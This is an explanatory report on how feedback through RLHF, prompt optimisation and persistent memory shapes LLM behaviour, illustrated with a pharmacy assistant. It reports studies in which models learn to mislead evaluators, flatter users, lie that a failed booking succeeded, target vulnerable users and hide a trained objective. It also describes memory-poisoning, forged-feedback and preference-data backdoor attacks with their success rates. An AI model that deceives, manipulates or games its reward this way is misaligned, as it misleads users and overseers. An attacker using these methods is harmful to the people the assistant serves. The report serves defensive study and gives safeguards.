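|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. After RLHF, the reading model produced more plausible invented quotations and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Wrong programs became harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that judges wrote. The judges put in as much effort as before, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference.

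However, the reading experiment had a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training program cut each story to 482 tokens, although the stories average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was.

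Chandna and colleagues repeated the version of the experiment with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both models the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full stories accounts for most of the improvement. Wen and colleagues had replied that missing information is realistic, because human evaluators can't check long documents in a few minutes.

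The correction covers one of the three experiments and does not include new human judges. The code for the programming experiment also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and nobody has repeated that experiment without the fault. Wen and colleagues' numbers are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but better evidence of what happens when neither the model nor its judge can check an answer. The pharmacy can avoid the worst of this problem by giving the assistant, the reward model and the reviewers the same dosage table.

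### Thumbs, hearts and the GPT-4o update

Users' ratings are cheaper than reviewers' labels, but a model can more easily raise them by pleasing people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with Llama 3 8B as the assistant and other language models as the users. The assistant was trained with KTO, a method that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer. In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

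In another setting, simulated users talked to the assistant about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise and encourage those users while giving the other 98% sound advice. The formula for the best policy in RLHF predicts the same behaviour because it sets the probabilities separately for each prompt. If the prompt shows what kind of user is writing, the majority's ratings do not stop the model from learning to encourage the minority.

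This kind of damage is hard to see in averages. If the pharmacy's assistant treated 2% of customers badly, a random sample of 100 conversations would miss all of them 13% of the time. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of flattery and toxicity and found no difference between the original model and the assistant trained with such users making up 2% of the total.

The researchers' remedies helped only in part. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having GPT-4o mini filter out harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying and instead talked users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch. Real users may behave differently from the simulated ones, who were often explicitly described as gullible. The researchers report that the result held without that description.

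In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta describe a reward model, trained on real user reactions, that predicts whether a reply will get a "love" reaction. They combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and love reactions rose by 28% in a live trial. They also report that optimising for these reactions led to reward hacking and required careful balancing with the other goals. Because the language model was trained to get love reactions, the rise does not show that its replies were better.

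The best-known failure followed an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, and within days users were posting examples of the assistant praising trivial messages, endorsing dangerous decisions and congratulating someone on stopping psychiatric medication.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published on 2 May, said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

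OpenAI did not test the update for flattery before release. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The user trial was a poor check on the thumbs ratings because both relied on much the same judgement. People who enjoy flattery will rate it highly and will also prefer the version that flatters them more.

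Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem without any training. This was only a partial fix. Removing the effects of training required the old weights, which OpenAI began restoring the next day. It said afterwards that it would test for flattery before releases and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking one.

### Flattery with unchanged weights

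A model can also drift towards flattery while its weights stay fixed. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that writes social media posts and sees how much attention its earlier posts received. The assistant makes later posts more provocative, which increases both attention and toxicity. The pharmacy would create a similar loop if a program kept adding the best-rated replies to the prompt as examples. Customers would rate agreeable replies highly, and the assistant would imitate those replies. A test set of fixed questions would not reveal the problem, because no ratings change the prompt during the test.

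Stored information about a user can have this effect without any ratings. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 messages each. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, each from someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models answered with no other context, with a student's chat history, or with a memory profile a model had extracted from that history. An answer counted as flattery if it did not suggest that the person had done something wrong.

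| Model | Flattery without context | Change with chat history, in points | Change with memory profile, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

GPT-4o classified the answers, and on a sample its labels matched the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time. The result for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, suggests the increase in flattery is avoidable. The increase doesn't always require context about the user, since Llama 4 Scout also flattered people 15 points more often after unrelated synthetic conversations.

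Jain and colleagues suspect that some of the increase came from an instruction to personalise the answer, which accompanied the memory profiles but not the chat histories. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) separated the effects of the profile and the instruction by swapping the stored text and the wording around it.

| Text in the prompt | Wording around it | Flattery, science questions | Flattery, moral questions |
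|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted memories | Memory instruction | 3.9% | 31.2% |
| Extracted memories | Ordinary chat | 3.2% | 20.0% |
| Chat history | Memory instruction | 2.4% | 21.4% |

The memories seem to matter more than the instruction on science questions, while on moral questions the two have similar effects and do the most harm together. Across the variations tested, extracted memories produced 2.38 times as much flattery as chat history on science questions and 1.55 times as much on moral ones. The researchers suspected that the memories lost too much detail, but shortening a text more did not steadily increase flattery. The problem may be which details the memories keep. A summary that keeps a user's opinions but drops the assistant's corrections would increase flattery, though this is untested.

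*PersistBench* (2026) describes three kinds of memory that can lead to flattery: a strong belief, a preference tied to the user's identity, and a claim to expertise. The claim to expertise is the hardest for the pharmacy to handle, because "This customer is a nurse" is useful if it leads the assistant to skip a basic explanation but dangerous if the assistant then accepts a wrong dose. The pharmacy can test for this by asking the same wrong-dose questions with an empty memory and with the customer's entries loaded.

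### Signs and safeguards

The warning signs depend on where the feedback acts.

| Method | How the fault shows | What can limit it | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, written or optimised | The automatic score rises, but people see no improvement | Fresh test questions; reading the new wording | A harmless-looking line can change behaviour, such as "be agreeable" |
| Memory | Answers become more agreeable when the memory is loaded | Leaving out opinions; testing with and without memory | Useful facts can also invite deference |
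| Best-of-n | A larger n raises the score, but reviewers stop preferring the winners | A smaller n; a better reward model | The winner may exploit the reviewers' own errors |
| DPO | Later copies of the weights win fewer human comparisons | Stopping early; pairs from the current policy | No separate reward model scores the new answers |
| RLHF | The reward keeps rising while human ratings level off or fall | KL penalty; stopping early; new labels | A small group of users may get bad answers |

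The KL penalty may add little beyond what stopping training early would achieve. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made training settle earlier but did not give better answers at the same distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The average KL divergence can also be small when the policy changes a lot for a few customers. If the policy moves by 5 nats on prompts from 2% of customers and stays the same for everyone else, the average is 0.1 nats. The pharmacy should look at the prompts with the largest changes as well as the average.

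Stopping early works only if the pharmacy has a measure of quality that training hasn't used. The formula from Aouad and colleagues describes how the limit should grow with more data, but its constants are unknown for any new task, so reviewers would have to compare answers from the saved copies of the weights.

New labels, especially with written critiques, helped Ye and Benton's graders stay accurate as the policy changed, but such labels are much less useful if the reviewers favor answers that agree with them. For the dose complaint, more labels from customers could reinforce the reward model's high scores for giving way.

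Using several reward models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each has the same error variance v and any two have errors with correlation ρ, the average of k models has an error variance of v·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). With a correlation of 0.6, averaging four models removes only 30% of the variance, and no number of models can remove more than 40%. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited by Aouad and colleagues, found that using several models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Human reviewers who all favor warm replies have the same limitation, so adding a pharmacist who checks only the dose may help more than adding another reviewer who judges the whole reply.

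Held-out human checks are the best protection against a faulty reward model, provided that the judges can tell good answers from convincing ones. The pharmacy could have a pharmacist check answers with the dosage table, the full conversation and no time limit, and keep the verdicts out of the training data. The pharmacist should check extra conversations in which customers disputed a dose or claimed expertise, since a random sample would contain few of them. If the results of these checks get worse while the thumbs-up rate improves, the pharmacy should stop training on the thumbs-up ratings.

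## Tampering with the feedback by outsiders

Suppose a company that makes a herbal sleep remedy wants the pharmacy's assistant to recommend it. The company's staff could praise the remedy on the feedback form, vote for every reply that mentions it, or publish a web page that the assistant might read. They wouldn't need to break into any computers, because the pharmacy itself uses the feedback. How much they could achieve depends on where the pharmacy sends that feedback.

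### False memories

Outsiders can easily reach an assistant's persistent memory because the assistant may save something from a document they wrote. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers who controlled only one document, such as a web page, an email or a file in a code project. The attack works only if the assistant saves a false memory about the user, loads it in a later session and acts on it.

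The researchers paired documents with false memories in 700 combinations. Of these, 500 concerned the user's preferences and beliefs or the assistant's manner, and 200 concerned actions the assistant should take. A language model judged the results.

| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a false instruction about actions | Acted on such an instruction once it was in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
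| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

The last column covers only tasks related to the false memory. The memory system loaded false instructions for 94% to 98% of related tasks, but for only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. The attack succeeded at all three steps in 41% to 74% of related conversations and in 3% to 66% of related tasks that called for action. It almost never succeeded in unrelated conversations or tasks. This limit would matter little to the maker of the sleep remedy, who only wants to reach customers who ask about sleep.

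Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. These attacks had already succeeded in the main experiment, so the figures show that public assistants are vulnerable but don't measure how often an untested attack would work.

The share of false preferences saved also depends on the program around the model. It fell to 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and 13.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when a separate model chose what to save after the conversation.

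Outsiders also have a commercial motive. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, a report on what they call AI recommendation poisoning. Pulipaka and colleagues cite it as evidence that outsiders can plant recommendations in an assistant's memory under realistic conditions.

### How long a false memory lasts

An agent that saves and loads memories freely is easier to mislead. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-OSS-120B, on 3,240 test cases. OpenClaw saved the false content in 34% of cases on average, and the saved content influenced a later session in 17% of those. For Hermes, the figures were 67% and 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw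 and 43% for Hermes.

Hermes has a looser policy than OpenClaw on what to save. It also puts its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw loads a memory only when the agent searches for one. Many of the tests gave the agent the false content directly instead of making it fetch the content, so the rates may differ in real use.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed one piece of false content through sequences of up to 60 tasks with five memory systems. They counted how often the agent did what the attacker wanted on later tasks. In the first setting below, the tasks were all of one kind, such as banking, and they tuned the attack to each memory system. In the second, the tasks were mixed and the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations.

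| Memory system | Later tasks affected, one kind of task | Later tasks affected, mixed tasks and a full memory | Share of loadings that included a later copy, one kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% | 4.7% | 63% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 1.5% | 37% |
| Letta | 46.3% | 0% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 2.6% | 46% |
| Memora | 29.8% | 5.3% | 52% |

A memory with many genuine entries gives some protection, because a false entry is less likely to be included in the prompt. However, part of the drop in the attack's success rate comes from mixing the tasks, and even a low rate per task can add up over a sequence. With Memora, the attacker succeeded at least once in 45% of the sequences.

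An agent that acts on a false memory may record what it did, which creates a new entry with the same content. Deleting the original entry would leave this copy in place. When false content reached the prompt later, it came at least partly from such copies in 37% to 63% of cases (last column).

### Screening memories

Pulipaka and colleagues first tried prompt-based defences. Telling the model not to form memories from outside documents stopped the attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.4 still saved 96.8% of the false preferences. Optimising the instruction with GEPA cut the rate to 6.2% or less on every model. When they then adapted the attack to the new instruction, the rate for Kimi K2.6 rose to 64.6%.

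They also combined the plain instruction with marking outside text as untrusted. Against the adapted attack, four of the six models saved at most 3% of the false preferences, but GPT-5.4 saved 26.4% and DeepSeek V4-Pro saved 56.4%.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, check memory entries twice. Before the agent saves an entry, a model scores it on questions such as who sent it, whether it could change the agent's behaviour and whether it contradicts other memories. The model checks saved entries again before they reach the prompt, and drops irrelevant entries, instructions from untrusted sources and unverifiable claims by outsiders.

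They tested the checks with five memory systems and four language models, using false information that arrived in emails and calendar invitations. Without a defence, the agents saved about 98% of it, and about 60% of the attacks changed what an agent did later. With the strictest checks, the attacks' average success rate fell below 12% on three models and to 20% on the fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B. The checks had little effect on ordinary work. With one memory system, for example, they typically lowered a measure of answer accuracy by 0.01 to 0.04. But the researchers were testing their defence against their own attack, and an attacker who knew about the checks might do better.

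Ordinary filters for prompt injection (instructions hidden in outside text) often miss attacks that look harmless. The best of four that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with explicit signs of manipulation, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Torres and colleagues found a wider gap with a similar filter, which caught 85% of their commanding messages and 6% of their polite ones. Nobody can tell from its wording whether a note about a supplier's new email address is true, so someone has to check where the note came from or ring the supplier.

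### False scores in prompt optimisation

A prompt optimiser reads customers' questions and a score for each answer, and an outsider may be able to influence either. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, measured the damage with GPT-4.1 and TextGrad, an optimiser that revises prompts in response to feedback. They ran it for 50 steps, mostly on harmful requests, and recorded the highest rate of harmful answers to new requests under any prompt from the run. The rate began at 0.07 or 0.08.

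| What the attacker controlled | Score used for optimisation | Change in the harmful-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| The questions | Helpfulness | −0.02 |
| The questions | Correctness | +0.18 |
| The score | Harmfulness, presented as helpfulness | +0.48 |
| The questions, with forged feedback inside them | Helpfulness | +0.23 |
| One question in ten, with forged feedback inside it | Helpfulness | +0.10 |
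| The questions, with forged feedback and a marked boundary | Helpfulness | +0.07 |

Harmful questions alone had little effect when the optimiser used the helpfulness score. After the first batch, it wrote a prompt that told the model to put safety first. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the score favoured safe answers, so they tried others that separate helpfulness from safety more cleanly. With these scores, harmful questions alone raised the rate by 0.16 to 0.18. A pharmacy that optimised only for correct answers could therefore unknowingly lose the protection that the helpfulness score seems to give.

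Forged feedback worked because the optimiser could treat part of a customer's question as a real score. When the researchers marked where each question began and ended, most of the effect disappeared, and the answers were no less helpful. The remaining effect of 0.07 still doubled the starting rate.

These figures describe the worst prompt in each run, and an operator might have stopped at a better one. A person who read the worst prompts would also have noticed the problem, since one contained an instruction to minimise refusals. But a sentence recommending a particular sleep remedy would be much easier to miss.

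### False preference pairs and votes

Early research on poisoned training data assumed that the attacker had a lot of control. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) considered an attacker who could add complete preference pairs, including the answers, to a public dataset. The false pairs, which made up about 1% of one dataset and 5% of another, favoured answers that praised or criticised a chosen company or group.

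Reward models trained on this data scored the attacker's answers higher than the ones people had originally chosen in 88% to 90% of comparisons. Models trained without the false pairs did so in 22% of comparisons on one dataset and 65% on the other. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%, so the usual test of a reward model would not have revealed the attack.

The researchers then trained a language model on the answers that the reward model scored highest. In most experiments, a single round of this training was enough to double how often the model wrote what the attacker wanted. The false pairs were hard to detect because they looked so much like honest ones. Training the language model and the reward model on separate data helped against the attack.

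The effect can also stay hidden until a question contains a particular phrase. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, altered 3% of the pairs in a dataset and trained 22 models on it with DPO. When the phrase was present, the models mentioned the attacker's chosen name more often, by an average of 1 to 82 percentage points depending on the model. Without the phrase, most behaved almost exactly like models trained on clean data. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average effect was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the one with 14 billion weights and 54 for the one with 32 billion.

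An ordinary user of a chatbot can't add answers to its training data. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, therefore studied an attacker who could only write prompts and vote on the replies. They assumed the provider trains directly on users' votes, mixes the attacker's votes with other people's feedback, and doesn't filter out suspicious ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows that a large provider has trained on votes, but not that it did so without filtering.

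The researchers simulated the votes and used KTO to train a model with 7 billion weights. In the standard test, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were false. When offered a true and a false statement about an invented animal, the model chose the false one between 51% and 65% of the time after training, up from 5%. Its general knowledge scores barely changed.

The effect on open questions depended on the subject. The model wrote code with a security flaw in 60% of its answers, but it did not repeat the false facts unprompted when trained on ordinary volumes of false examples. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were false, it repeated them only 16% of the time. It seems easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new falsehood. Training with DPO weakened the attack considerably, to about 11% on two-choice questions and 5% on open ones.

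In the most worrying result, 100 false examples about financial news, diluted among 10,000 honest ones, still led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false votes all push the model in one direction, and honest votes on other subjects don't counteract them. If so, the number of false votes matters more than their share, and collecting more feedback on unrelated questions gives little protection.

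If the pharmacy's customers voted on only 0.6% of replies, like the Google developers in the first section, the pharmacy would receive about 600 votes a month. A hundred false votes added in one month would make up one in seven votes, and a reviewer might well notice. Spread over a year, they would make up about one in 73. The pharmacy should therefore count each person's votes across the whole training set as well as month by month.

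### Are prompts the weaker channel?

Outsiders can reach feedback more easily when it is in the prompt than when it is used for training. One document was enough to plant a false memory, while the attacks on weights took at least a hundred votes, or 1% to 5% of the preference pairs, and had no effect until the next training run. People sometimes argue that this makes the prompt less secure, but access is only part of the risk.

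| Where the feedback goes | What an attacker needs | Amount of false feedback in the tests | Who is affected | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user's memory | A document that the assistant reads | One item | That user | Someone deletes the entry and its copies |
| A shared memory | The same, or a form that feeds the memory | Not measured | Anyone whose question brings up the entry | Someone deletes the entry and its copies |
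| An optimised system prompt | Influence over the questions or scores | 10% of questions or more | Every user | The operator restores the old prompt and cleans the data |
| A reward model | A way to add preference pairs | 1% to 5% of pairs | Everyone whose answers it selects or trains | Developers retrain it without the false pairs |
| The weights | Votes or preference pairs that reach training | 100 examples among 10,000, or 3% to 5% of pairs | Every user | Developers restore old weights or retrain |

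An outsider can easily attack a prompt by planting a false entry in the memory it draws on, but the damage is limited if that memory serves only one person. The entry is in plain text, the user can delete it, and other customers never receive it. If the outsider poisons the model's weights by planting false examples in the training data, every customer gets the altered model, and the developers have to find those examples before they can safely train again.

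If customers share a memory, however, a false entry can reach all of them, just as a mistaken entry in an agent's playbook can. An attacker would need no more access than to poison a personal memory, but could affect as many people as by poisoning the model's weights. The size of this risk is unknown, because Dash and colleagues left shared memories out of their study and the other memory experiments cited here also dealt with agents serving one user. A shared system prompt carries a similar risk if a program rewrites it from customers' feedback and releases it without review.

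Deletion also has limits. It may not remove the copies that Yang and colleagues found, and it can't recall a confidential email that the agent has already sent. People also can't delete a false entry until they recognise it as false.

This gives the pharmacy a reason to be careful about shared text, but not to prefer training. It can save each customer's corrections to that customer's own memory and require a pharmacist to approve anything that will affect others. If it trained the model on unreviewed votes instead, it would still be open to attack and have no readable text to check.

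### A checklist for the pharmacy's feedback form

1. Accept feedback only on a real conversation, and store the conversation, the sender and the date with it. This record also lets staff find everything that one sender submitted.
2. Limit how many votes one customer can contribute to a training set. A limit of three would force an attacker to use 34 accounts to cast 100 votes.
3. Treat a burst of similar comments as a reason to investigate. Dash and colleagues found that repeating a false claim could get it into an agent's memory, so ten matching comments may come from one person.
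4. Take ratings only from the form's own buttons. If a comment contains something that looks like a score, it should remain part of the comment.
5. Mark where each customer's text begins and ends before a model reads it, and tell the model that the text is material to assess, with no authority to give instructions. Test this again after every change of model.
6. Don't let a comment go straight into a shared memory or the system prompt. A named member of staff should approve the exact wording.
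7. Check claims about doses against the dosage table, and confirm any new product, web link, address or phone number with a source other than the comment.
8. Use different feedback to train the reward model and the assistant.
9. Before releasing a new prompt or new weights, count how often the assistant recommends each product on a fixed set of questions, and compare the counts with the previous version. Overall accuracy may not change even if someone has bought or forged a recommendation.

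## Checking what the feedback changed, and undoing it

Suppose the pharmacy runs its fixed set of questions after an update and finds that the assistant now recommends the herbal sleep remedy in 12 of 50 replies about insomnia, up from one. Staff need to know what changed, which feedback caused it, whether someone who read the records could have predicted the new behaviour, and how to reverse it. The answers depend on where the feedback went.

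| | What changed? | Which feedback caused it? | Could a reader have predicted the behaviour? | Can staff reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt line | The exact words | The comments stored with the line | Often, but only a test can confirm it | Yes, by restoring the old line |
| Memory entry | The exact words, and the replies for which the program loaded them | The conversation it came from, if the program kept it | Only with a log of what the program loaded | Yes, by deleting the entry and its copies |
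| Reward model | Its scores for a fixed set of replies | A set of pairs, rarely a single pair | Seldom, unless it follows a rubric | Yes, but anything trained on its scores stays changed |
| Weight update | Billions of numbers, and the answers to test questions | The training set as a whole | Rarely | Only as a whole, by restoring the old weights |

### Tracing a reply to a line of text

To investigate a bad reply, staff need the whole prompt that the model received, including memory entries, search results and anything else a program added. They also need the model's version and settings.

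Staff can test a suspected line by running the same questions with and without it. If the assistant recommends the remedy in 12 of 50 replies with the line and 1 of 50 without it, the line is very probably a cause. But the test can miss a cause when two lines have the same effect. If "suggest herbal products first" and a memory entry praising the remedy would each be enough alone, removing either one changes nothing. Staff should also add each suspected line on its own to a prompt that contains neither.

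The comments stored with a hand-written line usually explain why someone wrote it. Comments on an optimised prompt are less reliable as explanations because, as Chen's control experiment suggests, a revision can raise the score without a correct diagnosis. It is worth saving the parent prompt, the batch of answers and the scores for every revision, so that someone can check the diagnosis later.

### Finding an exploit in an optimised prompt

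An optimised prompt can also reveal a fault in the scoring. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used GEPA, which rewrites a prompt after studying its failures, in three settings where they had deliberately chosen rewards that a model could exploit. They also trained models by reinforcement learning in the same settings.

| Setting | Task | What earned the reward |
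|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint towards a wrong answer | Following the hint if there is one, and otherwise answering correctly |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to simulated users with false or speculative ideas, whose stored memories show how far they trust AI advice | Agreeing with the trusting users and not with the sceptical ones |
| Word Chain | Link words through common phrases, as in rock, roll, dice, and then criticise the result | Insisting that every link is sound, because the grader reads the criticism |

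One comparison covered prompts and trained models that exploited the reward about equally often. Most of the prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit in plain English. The exploit appeared less consistently in the trained models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. This held in all three settings.

One prompt from the flattery setting told the model to look through the user's memories. The model was to dismiss the user's suspicion as a delusion or the result of stress if the user consulted professionals or checked facts, and to confirm it if the user acted on advice without review. The trained models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they did not believe the user, but they very rarely mentioned treating trusting and sceptical users differently. Ordinary tests of flattery missed similar targeting in the models that Williams and colleagues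 trained, but a reviewer who read this prompt would almost certainly notice it.

Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the instructions that described the exploit and keep the rest. In general, the model using the edited prompt exploited the reward less often, scored lower on the reward that GEPA had optimised, and did better at what the researchers wanted. The remaining instructions therefore included some useful advice. Biddulph and Carroll also developed a way to remove lines that did not contribute to the reward, which leaves less text to search.

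The settings in this comparison favour prompts because the researchers picked exploits that a model can carry out without writing any reasoning. Exploits in programming tasks usually take planning, so they are easier to spot in the chain of thought.

In two of the three settings, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Some of what the trained models learned may be hard to put into words, in which case a prompt search would describe it only partly. Showing GEPA examples of a trained model's answers closed part of the gap, even when the examples left out the model's reasoning.

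An optimised prompt may also not mention a fault that the model already had. In an early version of Word Chain, the instructions asked for a ruthlessly critical assessment, but the model often wrote no criticism even before optimisation, so GEPA didn't need to add an instruction to hold back. The researchers had to ask for as many objections as possible before they could measure the change. If the pharmacy's assistant already gives in to customers about doses, an optimised prompt that doesn't mention this is no evidence that the reward discourages it.

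Deleting the obvious lines sometimes left wording that still set off the exploit. In one setting, the hint was a fake grading program containing an answer. After the deletion, a line describing the model as a "logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" still made it copy that answer more often. In the flattery setting, advice to use words like "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. The exploit was still less common than before the deletion, but the pharmacy would have to repeat its behavioural tests after deleting a line.

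A prompt search can also check a reward, using little compute, before anyone trains weights with it. In the flattery setting, the optimised prompts often told the model to send sceptical users to mental health professionals. This matched a criterion in the reward that favoured replies suggesting the user talk to a human. If the pharmacy found "never mention side effects" in a prompt optimised for customer ratings, it could correct the reward before using it for RLHF.

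### Readable instructions and faithful explanations

An instruction is readable if a person can understand it. It is a faithful explanation of what the model does only if a reader can use it to predict how the answers will change when someone edits or removes it. The "logic engine" line is readable, but few readers would guess its effect.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a similar problem in a system that its author had worked on. A revised prompt used the vocabulary that a judge model rewarded, and the share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. A reviewer could have approved every word of that prompt and still been wrong about what it achieved. In another incident, corrupted labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules. The loss is easy to overlook in the finished text,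 because the remaining lines may all be sensible, but comparing the new version with the old one would show it immediately.

Even an accurate description of one prompt may misrepresent the task. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), the optimiser GEPA wrote prompts for teams of agents that could query for information before acting. With Anthropic's Opus model, every run led to perfect success on new tasks, but one prompt had the agents always query, and two almost eliminated querying. Anyone who read only one of these prompts would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether queries were necessary. Running an optimiser several times shows which instructions recur.

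Optimised prompts can also become tedious to read. Singhal and colleagues report that TextGrad's prompts grew to up to 14.7 times their original length, and that 34% of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetition. A judge model flagged 85.8% of TextGrad's prompts for gaming the scoring criteria, compared with 37.2% of those from their own method, PrefPO. They have an interest in showing that PrefPO does better, but even its prompts were often flagged.

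### Probing a reward model

When a reward model outputs only a number, the pharmacy has to experiment to find out what affects the score. The basic test uses a controlled pair, two replies to the same question that differ in only one respect. Staff can take 200 correct replies, add a sentence of sympathy to each and measure how much the score rises. They can then put a wrong dose into the original replies and measure how much the score falls.

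Suppose the sympathetic sentence adds 0.6 to a reply's score on average and the wrong dose takes off 0.3. If the effects add up, a sympathetic reply with the wrong dose scores 0.3 higher than a plain reply with the right one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model predicts that a reviewer would prefer the dangerous reply 57% of the time. Staff should also score replies with both changes, since the effects may not add up.

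The pharmacy can use its stored pairs to find out where the 0.6 came from. Suppose reviewers chose the sympathetic reply in 65% of the pairs where only one reply expressed sympathy. That rate corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, so the reward model has learned roughly the preference the reviewers showed. If they chose it only half the time, the model may have picked up the preference indirectly, perhaps because sympathetic replies were also longer. Sorting the same pairs by reviewer would show whether one person was responsible.

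A language model asked to change one property of a reply may also tidy the grammar or shorten the reply, and the reward model may respond to those changes instead. To address this, Reber and colleagues proposed a method called RATE in 2024, in which the language model rewrites each reply to change the property and then rewrites the result to change it back. Comparing the reward model's scores for the two rewritten versions cancels much of the effect of rewriting.

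Controlled pairs test only for faults that someone has thought of. To look for others, staff can read the highest-scoring replies to many questions and check what they have in common.

Anyone can read a rubric's criteria, but *RubricBench* showed that the judge model may not apply them as written. Staff can therefore use controlled pairs here too. If removing the reason for a referral doesn't change the judge's verdict on "does it give a reason?", the judge isn't applying that criterion. When the scorer writes a judgement, staff should also swap the order of the two replies to check whether the scorer favours whichever comes first.

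### Comparing models before and after training

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a harmful objective trained into a language model. The objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models score highly, even when it knew the scores were mistaken. The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to hide its objective.

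Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can sometimes match to ideas. The team that failed had no access to the weights or the training data. A pharmacy that rents a model is in much the same position.

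The test was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the training data included documents that described the flaws outright, which a collection of preference pairs would not. Anthropic has also built a version on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, using documents about 52 flaws and DPO instead of reinforcement learning. It released the documents, so outside researchers can practise this kind of audit.

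*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's features through training, looking for those whose average strength rose or fell steadily with the reward. It also found that most of the improvement that carried over to new problems came from giving answers in a format the marking program could read. After GRPO training on school mathematics problems, a model scored 13 points higher on a different problem set, MATH-500, under strict marking, but only 3 points higher under lenient marking. The training runs were short, so longer ones may teach more mathematics.

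The pharmacy could use the same idea without access to the weights. If reviewers rate the trained assistant's replies as warmer than the old ones, staff can remove the opening sentence from both sets and ask for new ratings. If the difference disappears, training has mainly taught the assistant to open with a friendly sentence.

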